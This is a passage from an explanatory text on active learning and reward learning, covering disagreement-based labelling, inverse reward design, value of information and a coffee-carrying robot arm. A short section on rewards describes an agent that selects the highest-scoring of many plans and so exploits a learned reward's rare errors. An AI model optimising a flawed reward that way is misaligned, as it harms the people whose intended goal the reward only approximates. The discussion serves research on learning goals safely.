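A few extra labels can at least reveal that neither head has learned the intended rule. With two heads and two possible labels, exactly one head is right about any picture on which they disagree, so a single label always gives one head a perfect score. With labels for 16 such pictures, if both heads' predictions were unrelated to the intended rule, the better head would get only nine or ten right on average. DivDis would still keep that head, but a developer who saw its score would have good reason to look for other candidates.

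## Finding a cut-off point by asking only where candidates disagree

DivDis usually has only two heads to choose between, but many problems have far more candidates, often infinitely many. In active learning, a program chooses which cases a person labels, and the theory studies how many labels it takes to find a good candidate. The simplest example is finding a cut-off point on a line.

Suppose a kitchen robot has a sensor that rates the dirt on each plate from 0 to 1, and all ratings are equally common. The owner wants it to wash every plate at or above a certain rating, but the robot doesn't know which. Every number between 0 and 1 is a candidate for the cut-off. If the true cut-off is 0.3 and the robot uses 0.35, it fails to wash the 5% of plates rated in between. The aim is an error of at most 0.001, or one plate in a thousand.

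The owner could label randomly chosen plates, which researchers call passive learning. The labels narrow the cut-off to the gap between the dirtiest plate marked "leave" and the cleanest marked "wash". For every cut-off in that gap to be accurate enough, one labelled plate must lie within 0.001 below the true value and another within 0.001 above it. Getting both with 95% probability takes about 3,700 labels.

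Alternatively, the robot could ask about a plate rated 0.5. The answer rules out half of the candidates, and each further question about the middle of the remaining interval rules out half of those left. After ten questions the interval is 1/1,024 wide, so any cut-off in it will do.

A method's label complexity is the number of labels it needs to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence. For a target error ε, it is proportional to 1/ε with random labels and to log(1/ε) with repeated halving. An error of one in a million would take 3.7 million random labels, or 20 labels chosen by repeated halving. According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), the number of random labels needed grows as a power of 1/ε for any set of candidates that a program can learn from examples.

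### Keeping every candidate that fits the answers

Halving is easy here because cut-offs lie in order along a line, which goals rarely do. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner devised a method that works for any set of candidates, provided that one of them is right and the answers contain no mistakes. Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2014), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, set it out roughly as follows:

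1. Start with every candidate.
2. Take the next unlabelled case.
3. If all the remaining candidates give the same verdict on it, move on without asking.
4. If any two of them differ, ask for the label and discard every candidate that contradicts it.
5. When the budget of labels runs out, return any remaining candidate.

The robot therefore asks about a plate only if it lies in the disagreement region, the gap between the dirtiest plate labelled "leave" and the cleanest plate labelled "wash". It doesn't look for a plate in the middle of the gap. Hanneke (2011), in *Activized Learning*, calls this the least one can expect of a reasonable active learner, because the learner never asks for a label it could work out but doesn't look for especially informative cases.

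Even this modest rule makes nearly all the labels unnecessary. Suppose the true cut-off is 0.5 and the robot sees 3,700 plates, about 1,850 on each side. It asks about a plate only if that plate is closer to the cut-off than every earlier plate on the same side. The chance of asking is 1 for the first plate on a side, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. Over 1,850 plates these add up to about 8.1, so the robot asks about 16 questions in all. The final cut-off fits the labels of all 3,700 plates, including those the robot never asked about.

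Wiener and colleagues explain such savings by the size of the smallest set of labelled cases that rules out the same candidates as the full set. For a cut-off, this set contains two plates, one on each side of the gap. They prove that the size of this set determines how many questions the method asks, up to logarithmic factors.

Keeping track of every candidate is impractical for a neural network. Query by committee, which Freund, Seung, Shamir and Tishby analysed in 1997, instead draws a few candidates at random from those that still fit and asks about a case if they disagree on it. Two randomly drawn cut-offs disagree half the time about a plate in the middle of the gap, but only 18% of the time about a plate one-tenth of the way in from either end. The robot therefore tends to ask about the more informative plates. The two heads in DivDis resemble a committee, but they aren't a random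 sample of the rules that fit, so other rules may still disagree about a picture on which the heads agree.

### How quickly the disagreement region shrinks

The number of questions depends on how fast the answers shrink the disagreement region. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, measures this with the disagreement coefficient, θ:

θ = the largest value of D(r) / r, over all r above 0

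D(r) is the share of cases on which at least two candidates disagree, counting only candidates that differ from the right one on at most a share r of cases. If θ is small, the candidates close to the right one all differ from it on mostly the same cases, so one answer can test many of them.

In the plates example, the relevant candidates are the cut-offs within r of the true one. They disagree only about plates within r of that cut-off, a range 2r wide, so θ is 2.

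A linear separator is a rule that multiplies each feature of a case by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above zero. With d features and cases spread evenly in all directions, Hanneke gives a coefficient θ between 0.79 × √d and 3.14 × √d. For 100 features, that is between about 8 and 31. The coefficient grows with d because more features give the separator more directions to tilt in, and each tilt changes how different cases are classified.

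Hanneke proves that the Cohn-Atlas-Ladner method needs a number of labels that grows roughly in proportion to

θ × (d × ln θ + ln(1/δ)) × log(1/ε)

when the answers are free of errors, leaving out constants and a smaller logarithmic term. The factors have the following meanings:

- log(1/ε) reflects how many times the disagreement region has to halve. Ten halvings bring it below 0.001.
- θ reflects how accurate the remaining candidates must become before the region halves.
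- d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the candidates can label in every possible way. It is 1 for cut-offs, since no cut-off washes the cleaner of two plates and leaves the dirtier one. For the linear separators it equals the number of features.
- δ is the accepted probability of failure.

The proof shows how answers halve the region where candidates disagree. Suppose the region covers a share P of all cases. After enough answers from inside it, every remaining candidate is very likely to be wrong on at most 1/(2θ) of the region, which is P/(2θ) of all cases. By the definition of θ, candidates that close to the right one disagree on at most θ × P/(2θ) = P/2 of all cases. Each halving takes about the same number of answers however small the region has become, so the total number of answers grows with the number of halvings.

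The constants in the proof are loose. For the plates, with a target error of 0.001 and 95% confidence, the proof guarantees success after 2,450 labels, though the method typically needs about 16. For a target error of one in a million, the guarantee rises only to about 5,100 labels, compared with 3.7 million when examples are chosen at random. The formula is therefore a better guide to how the number of labels grows as the target error shrinks than to how many questions a particular robot will ask.

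### Why a narrow band is hard to find

Selective questions help much less with some simple rules. Suppose a fruit-picking robot should pick a mango only if its colour rating lies within a band 0.002 wide, somewhere between 0 and 1. Until the robot gets a "yes", each "no" rules out only the bands that contain that particular colour. The right band could still be almost anywhere else, so every mango of a new colour is in the disagreement region. On average, the robot needs about 500 questions to get its first "yes", the same as if it asked at random.

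Hanneke's formula for such bands gives the same figure. The disagreement coefficient is the larger of 4 and 1 divided by the band's width, so here it is 500. If a person showed the robot one ripe mango, the robot could skip this search and find the band's two edges by repeated halving, with about 20 questions for a target error of 0.001.

Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni (2007), in *A general agnostic active learning algorithm*, saw this pattern in simulations. Their program first asked about every case, for a time roughly inversely proportional to the width of the band, and then asked much less often.

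The mango problem is not rare. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, write that most of the interesting sets of candidates in learning theory seem to be like bands, where selective questions are little better than random ones in the worst case. They trace this to the star number, which is the largest number of cases where switching from some starting candidate to another can reverse the verdict on any one case and leave the rest unchanged. For cut-offs it is 2, because only the plates on either side of the cut-off can change alone. For bands there is no limit, since a narrow enough band can contain any single colour and no other.

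These worst cases partly reflect the number of labels needed to check the result. If no mango is ever ripe, a robot that assumes so is right from the start, but its owner would need many answers to be confident of that. In *Activized Learning*, Hanneke shows that, with error-free answers and a finite VC dimension, any passive method can be turned into an active one that needs fewer labels once the target error is small enough. The guarantee covers finding a good rule, but confirming that the rule is good may take more labels. Developers who want to confirm that a learned reward is right before deploying an agent need those labels too.

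### What one wrong answer can do

The Cohn-Atlas-Ladner method never brings back a discarded candidate. Suppose the true cut-off is 0.3, and the owner absent-mindedly says a plate rated 0.5 doesn't need washing. The robot discards every cut-off up to 0.5, including the right one. It then asks only about dirtier plates, and the owner correctly tells it to wash them all. It settles just above 0.5 and gets 20% of plates wrong, which is 200 times the target error. The robot can't detect the mistake from the later answers, because they all fit the remaining candidates.

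If the owner's mistakes are random, the robot can correct for them by repeating each question a few times. Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the robot asks each of its ten halving questions seven times, for 70 answers in total, and goes with the majority on each, there is at least a 97% chance that all ten majorities will be right.

Repeating a question doesn't help if the owner misjudges the same plate in the same way each time, or if no cut-off is right because the owner also cares about grease. Agnostic methods allow for all of these cases because they make no assumption about why the answers and the candidates don't match. The noise rate ν is the share of answers that the best candidate contradicts. These methods aim to find a candidate with an error of at most ν + ε.

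Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford developed A-squared (for "agnostic active"), the first general method of this kind. It estimates a range for each candidate's error rate and discards a candidate only if the low end of its range is above the high end of another's. Like the original method, it asks only about cases in the disagreement region, where the gap between two candidates' error rates is wider than across all cases, as it was for the DivDis heads.

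Dasgupta and colleagues found a way to do this without listing the candidates. For each new plate, their algorithm trains two models, one that must label the plate "wash" and one that must label it "leave". If one model has a much higher error rate on the plates seen so far, the algorithm infers that the best candidate would give the other model's verdict, and records that verdict without asking. Otherwise, it asks the owner. Both models must agree with every inferred verdict, but they may contradict the owner's answers, which include the mistakes and so are a less reliable guide to the best candidate.

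In one simulation, the target was a band from 0.4 to 0.6 and a random 10% of labels were wrong. The algorithm asked about 2,141 of 10,000 cases. Its early questions were spread over the whole range, and the later ones clustered around the band's two edges.

Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010) point out in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* that a faulty assumption or a crude approximation can still make such methods permanently discard the best candidate. Their alternative never rules a candidate out. For each case, it finds the best candidate and the best one that gives the opposite verdict. The closer the two error rates, the more likely it is to ask for a label. It then weights each answer by 1 divided by the probability of having asked, so an answer to a question with a one-in-ten chance of being asked counts ten times. The weighted answers give an unbiased estimate of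 any candidate's error rate, even if a developer thinks of the candidate only after the labelling is finished, which helps when the original list may have left out the intended goal.

### Why near-ties are expensive

Any method needs many answers when the answers barely favour one candidate. Suppose two candidates remain, they disagree about 20% of plates, and the owner's answers on those plates match the better candidate 52.5% of the time. The better candidate then contradicts 9.5% of all answers and the other contradicts 10.5%, a difference of one percentage point. It takes about 1,080 answers on the disputed plates for the majority to favour the better candidate with 95% probability. If the difference were a tenth of a point, it would take about 108,000. Choosing the plates carefully doesn't help if the owner's answers are equally close to 50-50 on all of them.

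In general, the tilt in the answers is proportional to ε/ν. The number of tosses needed to detect a biased coin is proportional to 1 divided by the square of the tilt, so the number of labels needed is proportional to (ν/ε)². Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that, for any noise rate between 0 and 1/2, there are problems for which every active method needs at least a fixed multiple of (ν/ε)² labels.

The term comes from the worst arrangement of errors, and many arrangements are milder. When Dasgupta and colleagues made a random share of labels wrong throughout the range, their algorithm still needed exponentially fewer questions to find a cut-off than the number of cases it saw. The reduction was smaller when the errors were concentrated around the cut-off. Under the noisy-choice model, people make more mistakes when the options are close, so their errors probably tend to cluster near the cut-off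 too.

For small target errors, the algorithm needs about θ × d × (ν/ε)² labels, compared with d × ν/ε² for random labelling, ignoring constants and logarithms. The ratio is θ × ν. For a cut-off with a noise rate of 1%, this is 0.02, a large saving. For the separators with 100 features and a noise rate of 10%, it is between 0.8 and 3.1, so the formula gives little or no saving. The algorithm is also guaranteed never to need many more labels than random labelling.

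In June 2025, *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* summarized earlier research as showing that active learning can't do much better than passive learning in general if the errors can take any form. Later that year, *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removed θ from the main term. For every set of candidates, the new method's main term is that of passive learning multiplied by a factor proportional to the noise rate. Ignoring constants, this suggests a saving of about a hundredfold at a noise rate of 1%.

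The saving is consistent with Kääriäinen's limit, because multiplying the ν/ε² questions that passive learning needs by ν gives (ν/ε)². But it doesn't make the ripe mango easier to find. When the answers contain no errors, the main term is zero, and the number of questions the robot needs depends on the smaller terms.

Even fewer answers may be needed if the person always gives the same answer about the same case, even though no candidate matches all the answers. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) shows that choosing between two candidates can take far fewer answers under this assumption, and leaves larger sets of candidates as an open problem.

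### Leaving some disagreements unsettled

Other methods save labels by asking about only part of the disagreement region. *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2014) uses a predictor that can abstain. The predictor abstains as rarely as it can without contradicting any remaining candidate on more than a small, fixed share of cases. The method asks a person only about the cases on which the predictor abstains.

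Suppose the mango robot's remaining candidates are all the bands up to 0.002 wide, and the permitted share is also 0.002. The disagreement region covers every colour, but a predictor that always outputs "unripe" disagrees with each candidate on at most 0.002 of mangoes. It therefore never needs to abstain, and the robot asks no questions. For linear separators with evenly spread cases, Zhang and Chaudhuri's guarantees match those of methods designed for that problem and are better than those of methods that query the whole disagreement region.

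*Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) lets the finished classifier abstain as well, on cases where the labels are close to a coin toss. Noisy problems need so many labels because of these near-ties. A classifier that doesn't have to decide them needs exponentially fewer labels than passive learning or active learning without abstention. The learner also stops asking about them. An agent that relied on such a classifier would still need a default action for the undecided cases.

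### What carries over to rewards

These results apply directly to a reward function that only marks behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable. A person's choice between two chat replies can serve as a label in much the same way. The mango example also shows that if the behaviour developers want is rare, they should give the agent an example of it before letting it choose its own questions.

The guarantees assume that the cases come from the same mix that the agent will face later. Hanneke shows that if the mix changes but no kind of case becomes more than twice or less than half as common, the disagreement coefficient can rise at most fourfold. A candidate's rate of disagreement with the right one can at most double under the same change. Neither limit holds if the agent later faces a kind of case that was absent from the original mix, like the cow in the desert.

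An agent also changes the mix of plans by choosing among them. Suppose a learned reward is wrong about one plan in 10,000, and scores those plans above all the others. Its error rate on randomly chosen plans is only 0.0001. But if the agent considers 10,000 random plans and carries out the one with the highest score, it has a 63% chance of carrying out a bad one.

The theory also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose two candidates for the kitchen robot use the same, correct cut-off, but only one keeps antique plates out of the dishwasher, which would ruin them. If one plate in 10,000 is an antique, the candidates differ on 0.0001 of cases, well within the target error of 0.001, so either counts as a success. But if ruining an antique is as bad as 10,000 ordinary mistakes, the candidate that allows this does as much harm on average as one that gets every ordinary plate wrong.

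The Cohn-Atlas-Ladner method would at least request a label for an antique if one came up, because the two candidates disagree about it. The chance of an antique coming up among 3,700 plates is only 31%. Zhang and Chaudhuri's method might not request a label even then, since it uses fewer labels by leaving small disagreements unsettled.

Giving more weight to serious errors would help, and Hanneke mentions work that extends the disagreement coefficient to other ways of scoring mistakes. But whoever sets the weights has to know that antiques matter, and the robot can ask about an antique only if it encounters or can imagine one.

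## Choosing the question by what its answer is worth

An answer about an antique plate can be worth far more than one about an ordinary plate. An answer's worth can mean how much the agent learns about the goal or how much better it then acts, and the two can be very different.

### A written reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward function by trying one out, watching what the agent does and adjusting the function until the behaviour looks right. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that an agent should treat the finished function as evidence about the intended goal, not as its definition. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a pot of gold and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test grounds contain no lava, so she doesn't think to penalise it, and a robot that took her reward function literally would later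 drive through some. But a function that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in her tests, so her choice is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

An agent that reasons this way accounts for its uncertainty about what Alice thinks of lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it plan cautiously and go around the lava. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) has the agent ask questions instead.

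In their example, Alice is designing a program that buys plane tickets. She likes cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid a red-eye (an overnight flight). Her first reward function penalises only the price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stopover. She adds a penalty for stopovers, the program picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. But she has forgotten to penalise red-eyes, and the program later buys a ticket for one.

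Alice's final function shows only that the $7 flight was the best one available, which would be true whether or not she minded red-eyes. So the program offers her two new reward functions and asks which is better. Both ignore stopovers. One would lead it to buy an $8 daytime flight and the other a $6 red-eye. Alice wants neither flight, but her choice shows whether avoiding a red-eye is worth $2 to her.

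The program interprets her choice with a version of the noisy-choice model:

P(Alice picks w, if her goal is r) ∝ exp(β × V(w, r))

Here w is one of the reward functions on offer, V(w, r) is the score under goal r of the behaviour that w produces in the training environment, and β is Alice's reliability. The program then applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the probability of each candidate goal by the probability that someone with that goal would have given this answer, and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

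Suppose two candidates are equally likely, one with a $3 penalty for red-eyes and one with none. The two flights are otherwise alike, a dollar counts as one point, and β is 1. With the penalty, the daytime flight is better by one point, and Alice would pick it 73% of the time. Without the penalty, it is worse by two points, and she would pick it 12% of the time. If she picks it, the probability of the penalty rises from 50% to 86%.

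### Counting an answer in bits

Mindermann and colleagues choose each set of reward functions by its expected information gain:

expected information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, if r is the goal)

The average runs over the candidate goals, weighted by their probabilities. H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. If the possible answers have probabilities p1, p2 and so on, then

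H = −(p1 × log₂ p1 + p2 × log₂ p2 + …)

Before Alice answers, the program assigns a 43% probability to her choosing the daytime flight, so the entropy of her answer is 0.98 bits. Given her goal, the entropy would be 0.84 bits with the penalty and 0.53 without it, or 0.68 on average. The expected information gain is the difference, 0.30 bits.

The subtraction removes the unpredictability that comes from Alice's own wavering, which carries no information about her goal. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) tests methods that learn a goal by asking an expert to demonstrate what to do from a chosen starting point. Its grid world contains a "jail", a cell that nobody can leave, where the expert moves at random because every move is equally bad. An earlier method without the subtraction looked for places where the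 expert's moves were hardest to predict, so it kept asking for demonstrations from the jail and learned nothing useful.

There are about 75 million ways to choose five reward functions from a pool of 100. To look for the most informative set, Mindermann and colleagues start with one function and keep adding whichever raises the expected gain most, which takes about 500 evaluations. This did as well as searching 10,000 random sets. In another version, the designer sets the weight of one or a few features, such as the number of stopovers, and the program sets the other weights to the values that make the answer most informative. The designer could use sliders and watch how the behaviour changes.

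### What the experiments found

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a grid where the agent should approach "hot" objects and avoid "cold" ones. They usually used a million candidate goals. After each of 20 questions, they measured the agent's regret in 100 new environments.

Small sets were useful even when the program chose them at random. In a test with 10,000 candidates, offering all of them at once gave the best result on the first question, but small sets led to lower regret after as few as five questions. Someone who picks from the full list keeps showing which behaviour is best in training, while a choice between two mediocre options can reveal something new, as it did with the red-eye. Choosing the sets by information gain worked much better than choosing them at random. The advantage grew with each question, because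 less uncertainty remained and a random question was less likely to reduce it.

The method could also learn goals in which features interact, even though each reward function it offered was a simple weighted sum. This worked only if the candidate goals allowed for interactions. When they didn't, the agent became confident about its goal but did badly in new environments.

A computer program gave all the answers, using the same formula and the same value of β that the agent assumed, so the agent had a perfect model of the person's mistakes. No real agent has one, and the experiments don't show how well designers can compare reward functions. Mindermann and colleagues also note that the method can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment. The method would therefore have helped Alice with the red-eye but not with the lava.

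### What an answer is worth

If every flight on Alice's usual route leaves in the daytime, the question about red-eyes still yields 0.30 bits, but the answer will never change which ticket the program buys there. Value of information measures the improvement in the agent's decisions instead:

value of information = average best expected score after the answer − best expected score now

The agent values a question by averaging the worth of its possible answers, weighted by how likely each is. It should ask if that average outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

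The idea comes from decision analysis. Raiffa and Schlaifer set out calculations of this kind in 1961, and Howard developed them in 1966, arguing that probabilities alone can't show how much an uncertainty matters to someone making a decision. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) applied the idea to software that makes decisions for a user and has to find out what the user wants. Boutilier gives each question a penalty, which can reflect the user's mental effort as well as time and computation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language agents.

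In the earlier payoff table, A scores 10 under R1 and 0 under R2, B does the reverse, and the compromise C scores 7 under either. If R1 and R2 are equally likely, A and B average 5 each, so the agent's best choice without asking is C, which scores 7. An answer that settles which reward was meant lets the agent pick the action that scores 10, so the answer is worth 10 − 7 = 3.

An agent that is already 90% sure of R1 would choose A without asking, for an expected score of 9, so the answer is worth only 1.

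| Probability of R1 | Best action without asking | Expected score | Information in the answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C | 7 | 1 bit | 3 |
| 70% | A or C | 7 | 0.88 bits | 3 |
| 80% | A | 8 | 0.72 bits | 2 |
| 90% | A | 9 | 0.47 bits | 1 |
| 99% | A | 9.9 | 0.08 bits | 0.1 |

As the agent's confidence rises from 50% to 70%, the answer becomes less informative but keeps the same value, because the compromise scores 7 throughout. If asking a question lowers the score by 2 points, the agent should stop asking once it is 80% sure. An answer that might be wrong would be worth less.

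Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, offer a measure for developers who have no probabilities they trust. For each action, they calculate the most it could lose under any remaining candidate, compared with the best action for that candidate. They then choose the action with the smallest worst loss. In the example, this is C, which loses at most 3. If that is more than the developer can accept, Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more evidence where possible. The figure stays at 3 even if R1 is 99% likely, so the measure is safe but sometimes very cautious.

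### A full bit that is worth nothing

Bajgar and colleagues give an example in which information and value point to different questions. An agent has to make two separate choices:

- In the first, the left action scores either 5 or 7, with equal probability, and the right action scores 1.
- In the second, each action has a 90% chance of scoring 3 and a 10% chance of scoring 2, independently of the other.

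In the first choice, the two candidate reward functions have the same best action. Learning which is right gives the agent one bit of information but is worth nothing, since it should go left in either case. In the second, the agent can expect 2.9 from either action without asking and 2.99 if it learns both scores, so the answers are worth 0.09. An older method chooses the question with the most uncertainty about how the expert would act. It rates the first at 1 bit and the second at 0.86, so it would choose the useless question.

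How much this matters depends on the task. Bajgar and colleagues compared a method that seeks information about the reward function with one that seeks information about the agent's own mistakes. In a grid with 64 cells, where the agent could start anywhere, the two did about equally well. In a grid with 100 cells and only two possible starting points, a version of the second method that also gave more weight to places the agent would often visit did much better, and reached zero regret by the fiftieth question. Without that weighting, the second method did no better than the first, so most of the gain came from ignoring parts of the grid the agent would rarely see.

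Choosing questions by value of information can also fail if the agent evaluates only one question at a time. Suppose an agent is buying a shirt. A shirt in the right colour and size is worth 10, any other shirt is worth 0, and a gift voucher is worth 6. There are two equally likely colours and two equally likely sizes. With no answers, a shirt is worth 2.5 on average, so the agent should buy the voucher. Learning only the colour or only the size raises that average to 5, so the voucher is still better. Either answer alone is therefore worth nothing, but learning both is worth 4, because the agent can then buy the right shirt instead of the voucher.

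Boutilier points out that an agent that looks only one question ahead would never start asking in such a case. He proposes planning questions and decisions together, as a sequence. This takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to consider every belief that the answers might lead it to.

### Asking only about what separates the best plans

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) still measures the value of a question in bits of information, but counts only information that bears on the decision. In its example, a robot has four moves in which to collect food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. The map contains a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Two routes could be the best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, but one collects the apple and the other the corn. A method for learning the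 whole reward function asks about all four foods. Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) needs only two questions, one about the apple and one about the corn.

IDRL chooses a question in three steps:

1. It draws several reward functions at random from those that its current beliefs make plausible, and finds a good policy for each. A policy is a rule for how to act in every situation.
2. It picks the two policies, π1 and π2, for which it is least certain of the difference in total reward, G(π1) − G(π2).
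3. It asks the question with the highest expected information gain about that difference.

Each route's total reward is the sum of the rewards for the foods it collects. Both routes collect the cherry, so its reward cancels out when the robot subtracts one total from the other. Lindner and colleagues use the size of the difference, instead of asking only which policy is best, because it hardly matters which of two nearly equal policies the agent follows.

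They also trained two simulated robots to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The table shows the regret after 20 questions, each a request to rate a short clip of behaviour.

| How the program chose its questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the whole reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, with candidate policies updated only once | 7.6 | 12 |

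Choosing questions to learn about the whole reward worked no better than choosing them at random. IDRL found much better policies because its learned reward was more accurate in the parts of the corridor that mattered, though not necessarily more accurate overall.

The savings were smaller elsewhere. In a driving simulation, IDRL did only slightly better than asking questions to learn about the whole reward. On eight standard robot tasks with 1,400 comparisons each, it learned faster on average but did worse than random questions on a few. IDRL also has to keep training candidate policies. In the corridor, this took about 40 hours of computing, compared with two or three for the other methods, so IDRL makes sense only when people's answers are expensive. Here too, a program answered all the questions instead of people.

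Skipping the pear makes sense only if the map never changes. If someone later removes a wall and the robot can reach the pear, it won't have learned whether the person likes pears. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may be a poor way to learn a reward for use in other environments, and suggest choosing policies that do well across a range of environments. IDRL could therefore miss a candidate goal that goes wrong only in new situations.

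When an agent has to be ready for many environments, the value of a question depends more closely on how much information its answer gives. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies rewards that must still work when actions have different effects. It suggests that a learned reward is least reliable in the environments that would yield the most new information, which makes them the most valuable to ask about. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) finds a similar pattern for agents that explore without asking anyone. Seeking information for its own sake helps these agents when an adversary can choose the goal after seeing what data they have collected. If the reward function is fixed, it brings no advantage and can do harm.

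If the decision is known in advance, it is natural to choose only questions that help make that decision. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) describes a method of asking clinicians which of two sets of patient outcomes is better. The method selects the comparisons that reveal most about the share of patients of a given type for whom treatment is preferable, because that share alone determines whether to treat patients of that type.

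### Disagreement or information gain

A simpler rule is to train several reward models and ask about the pair of clips they disagree on most. If a share p of the models predicts that the person will prefer one clip, the disagreement is p × (1 − p), which is highest when the models split evenly. When every model gives a probability of 0 or 1, information gain ranks questions in the same order. The two rules differ when some models give probabilities in between, because disagreement counts every model's prediction equally, however confident it is. Information gain should therefore choose better questions.

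Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, compared the rules for agents that learn only from recorded behaviour. They first found that on many standard tasks, an agent trained with the same reward for everything did about as well as one trained with the true reward, so almost any learned reward would have looked good. They therefore concentrated on five tasks where the reward mattered. In the table, random behaviour scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 100.

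| Task | Random questions | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

Choosing questions by disagreement worked best on three of the five tasks, by information gain on one, and at random on one. Shin and colleagues write that disagreement beat random questions on all five, but in their results random questions did better on the traffic task. Each result is an average of only three training runs, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. How the researchers produced multiple predictions to compare mattered at least as much as which rule they used. When they got these predictions by randomly switching off parts of a single model, both rules usually did worse than random questions.

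They also ran a small study in which six people taught an agent where to go in the medium maze. Disagreement again did best, scoring 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. This is modest evidence that the results from simulated answers carry over to real ones, at least for a task as simple as reaching a place in a maze.

### When every look at the reward has a price

The methods so far mostly work with a fixed number of questions. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) let the agent decide how many to ask. After each action, the agent chooses whether to see the reward it has just earned. It receives the reward either way, but seeing it incurs a fixed penalty. The agent aims to maximise total reward minus total penalties.

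The simplest version is a row of slot machines, called a multi-armed bandit. The agent pulls one lever at a time and can pay to see whether it won. It should do all its looking early. If looking isn't worth the price now, it won't be worth it later, because the agent learns nothing without looking and will have fewer pulls left to use what it finds out.

The hard part is knowing when to stop. In principle, the agent could calculate this exactly by working backwards from the last pull through every possible count of wins and losses on each machine. With K machines and n pulls, the number of combinations of these counts grows as n to the power 2K. For 6 machines and 10,000 pulls, a case that Krueger and colleagues tested, this is about 10⁴⁸, far too many for any computer.

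Looking only one step ahead makes the calculation easy, but it makes the agent stop too soon. Suppose the agent has seen one machine win 8 times out of 10 and another win 5 times out of 10. One more observation can't change which looks better, so its calculated value is zero and the agent stops observing. But if the agent started by treating all win rates as equally likely, there is still about a 9% chance that the second machine is better, and there may be thousands of pulls left.

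Krueger and colleagues instead estimate how many observations in a row it would take to change which option the agent prefers. The agent keeps paying to observe as long as that many observations would cost less in total than a set multiple of the loss it expects from committing to its current preference. This rule was never quite the best in their tests, but it was more robust than the alternatives to changes in the price of an observation.

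In tasks with many situations, the agent can also save money by not paying to see rewards it will receive whatever it does. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so knowing what that position is worth can't improve any move. Krueger and colleagues built a small environment in which a single path splits at the end, and only the two final squares are worth paying to see. Agents that estimated the value of information for each square did better there than those that paid to see every square a set number of times. In a chain of ten squares with a reward only at the end, the agents that estimated the value of information earned more reward but paid for so many observations that they did worse overall. When the price was high, an agent that never looked did surprisingly well on the chain, probably because the task was hard and its initial beliefs were optimistic.

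## A robot carrying coffee and a person who answers imperfectly

In most of the experiments on choosing questions, a program answered, and its mistakes followed the pattern the learner expected. But people overlook things, change their minds and find some comparisons too close to judge. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues study a robot arm that learns to carry a mug of coffee across a cluttered table. The person teaching it keeps the mug upright and close to the table, but has too much to think about to keep a steady distance from a laptop.

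The robot's reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of its behaviour such as the tilt of the mug or the distance to the laptop. The robot knows the features but has to learn the weights. If the distance to the laptop varies widely across the demonstrations, the person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have been concentrating on the mug.

### Detecting what the teacher neglected

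The robot looks for neglected features with a method that Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) introduced in *Robots That Know What to Ask*. It assumes that people produce demonstrations according to this formula:

P(path) ∝ exp(sum over features of attention × weight × feature value)

If the person's attention to the laptop is zero, the laptop's weight drops out of the formula. Every possible weight then fits the demonstrations equally well, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not help determine the right one.

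The robot can still tell which features the person controlled, because those vary little from one demonstration to the next. What counts as high variation depends on the feature, so the researchers first simulate demonstrators who attend to each feature and others who ignore it. The robot then works out which set of neglected features best explains the variation it sees. A language model separately picks out features that are probably irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple.

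A standard learner would start its questioning from whatever the demonstrations suggest about every weight, including accidental patterns in how the arm passed the laptop. Its first few questions would go towards correcting those false beliefs. Merker and colleagues instead edit the robot's beliefs before it asks anything:

- For features that the person taught well, the robot keeps what it has learned.
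- For neglected features, it treats all weights as equally plausible.
- For irrelevant features, it assumes a weight close to zero.

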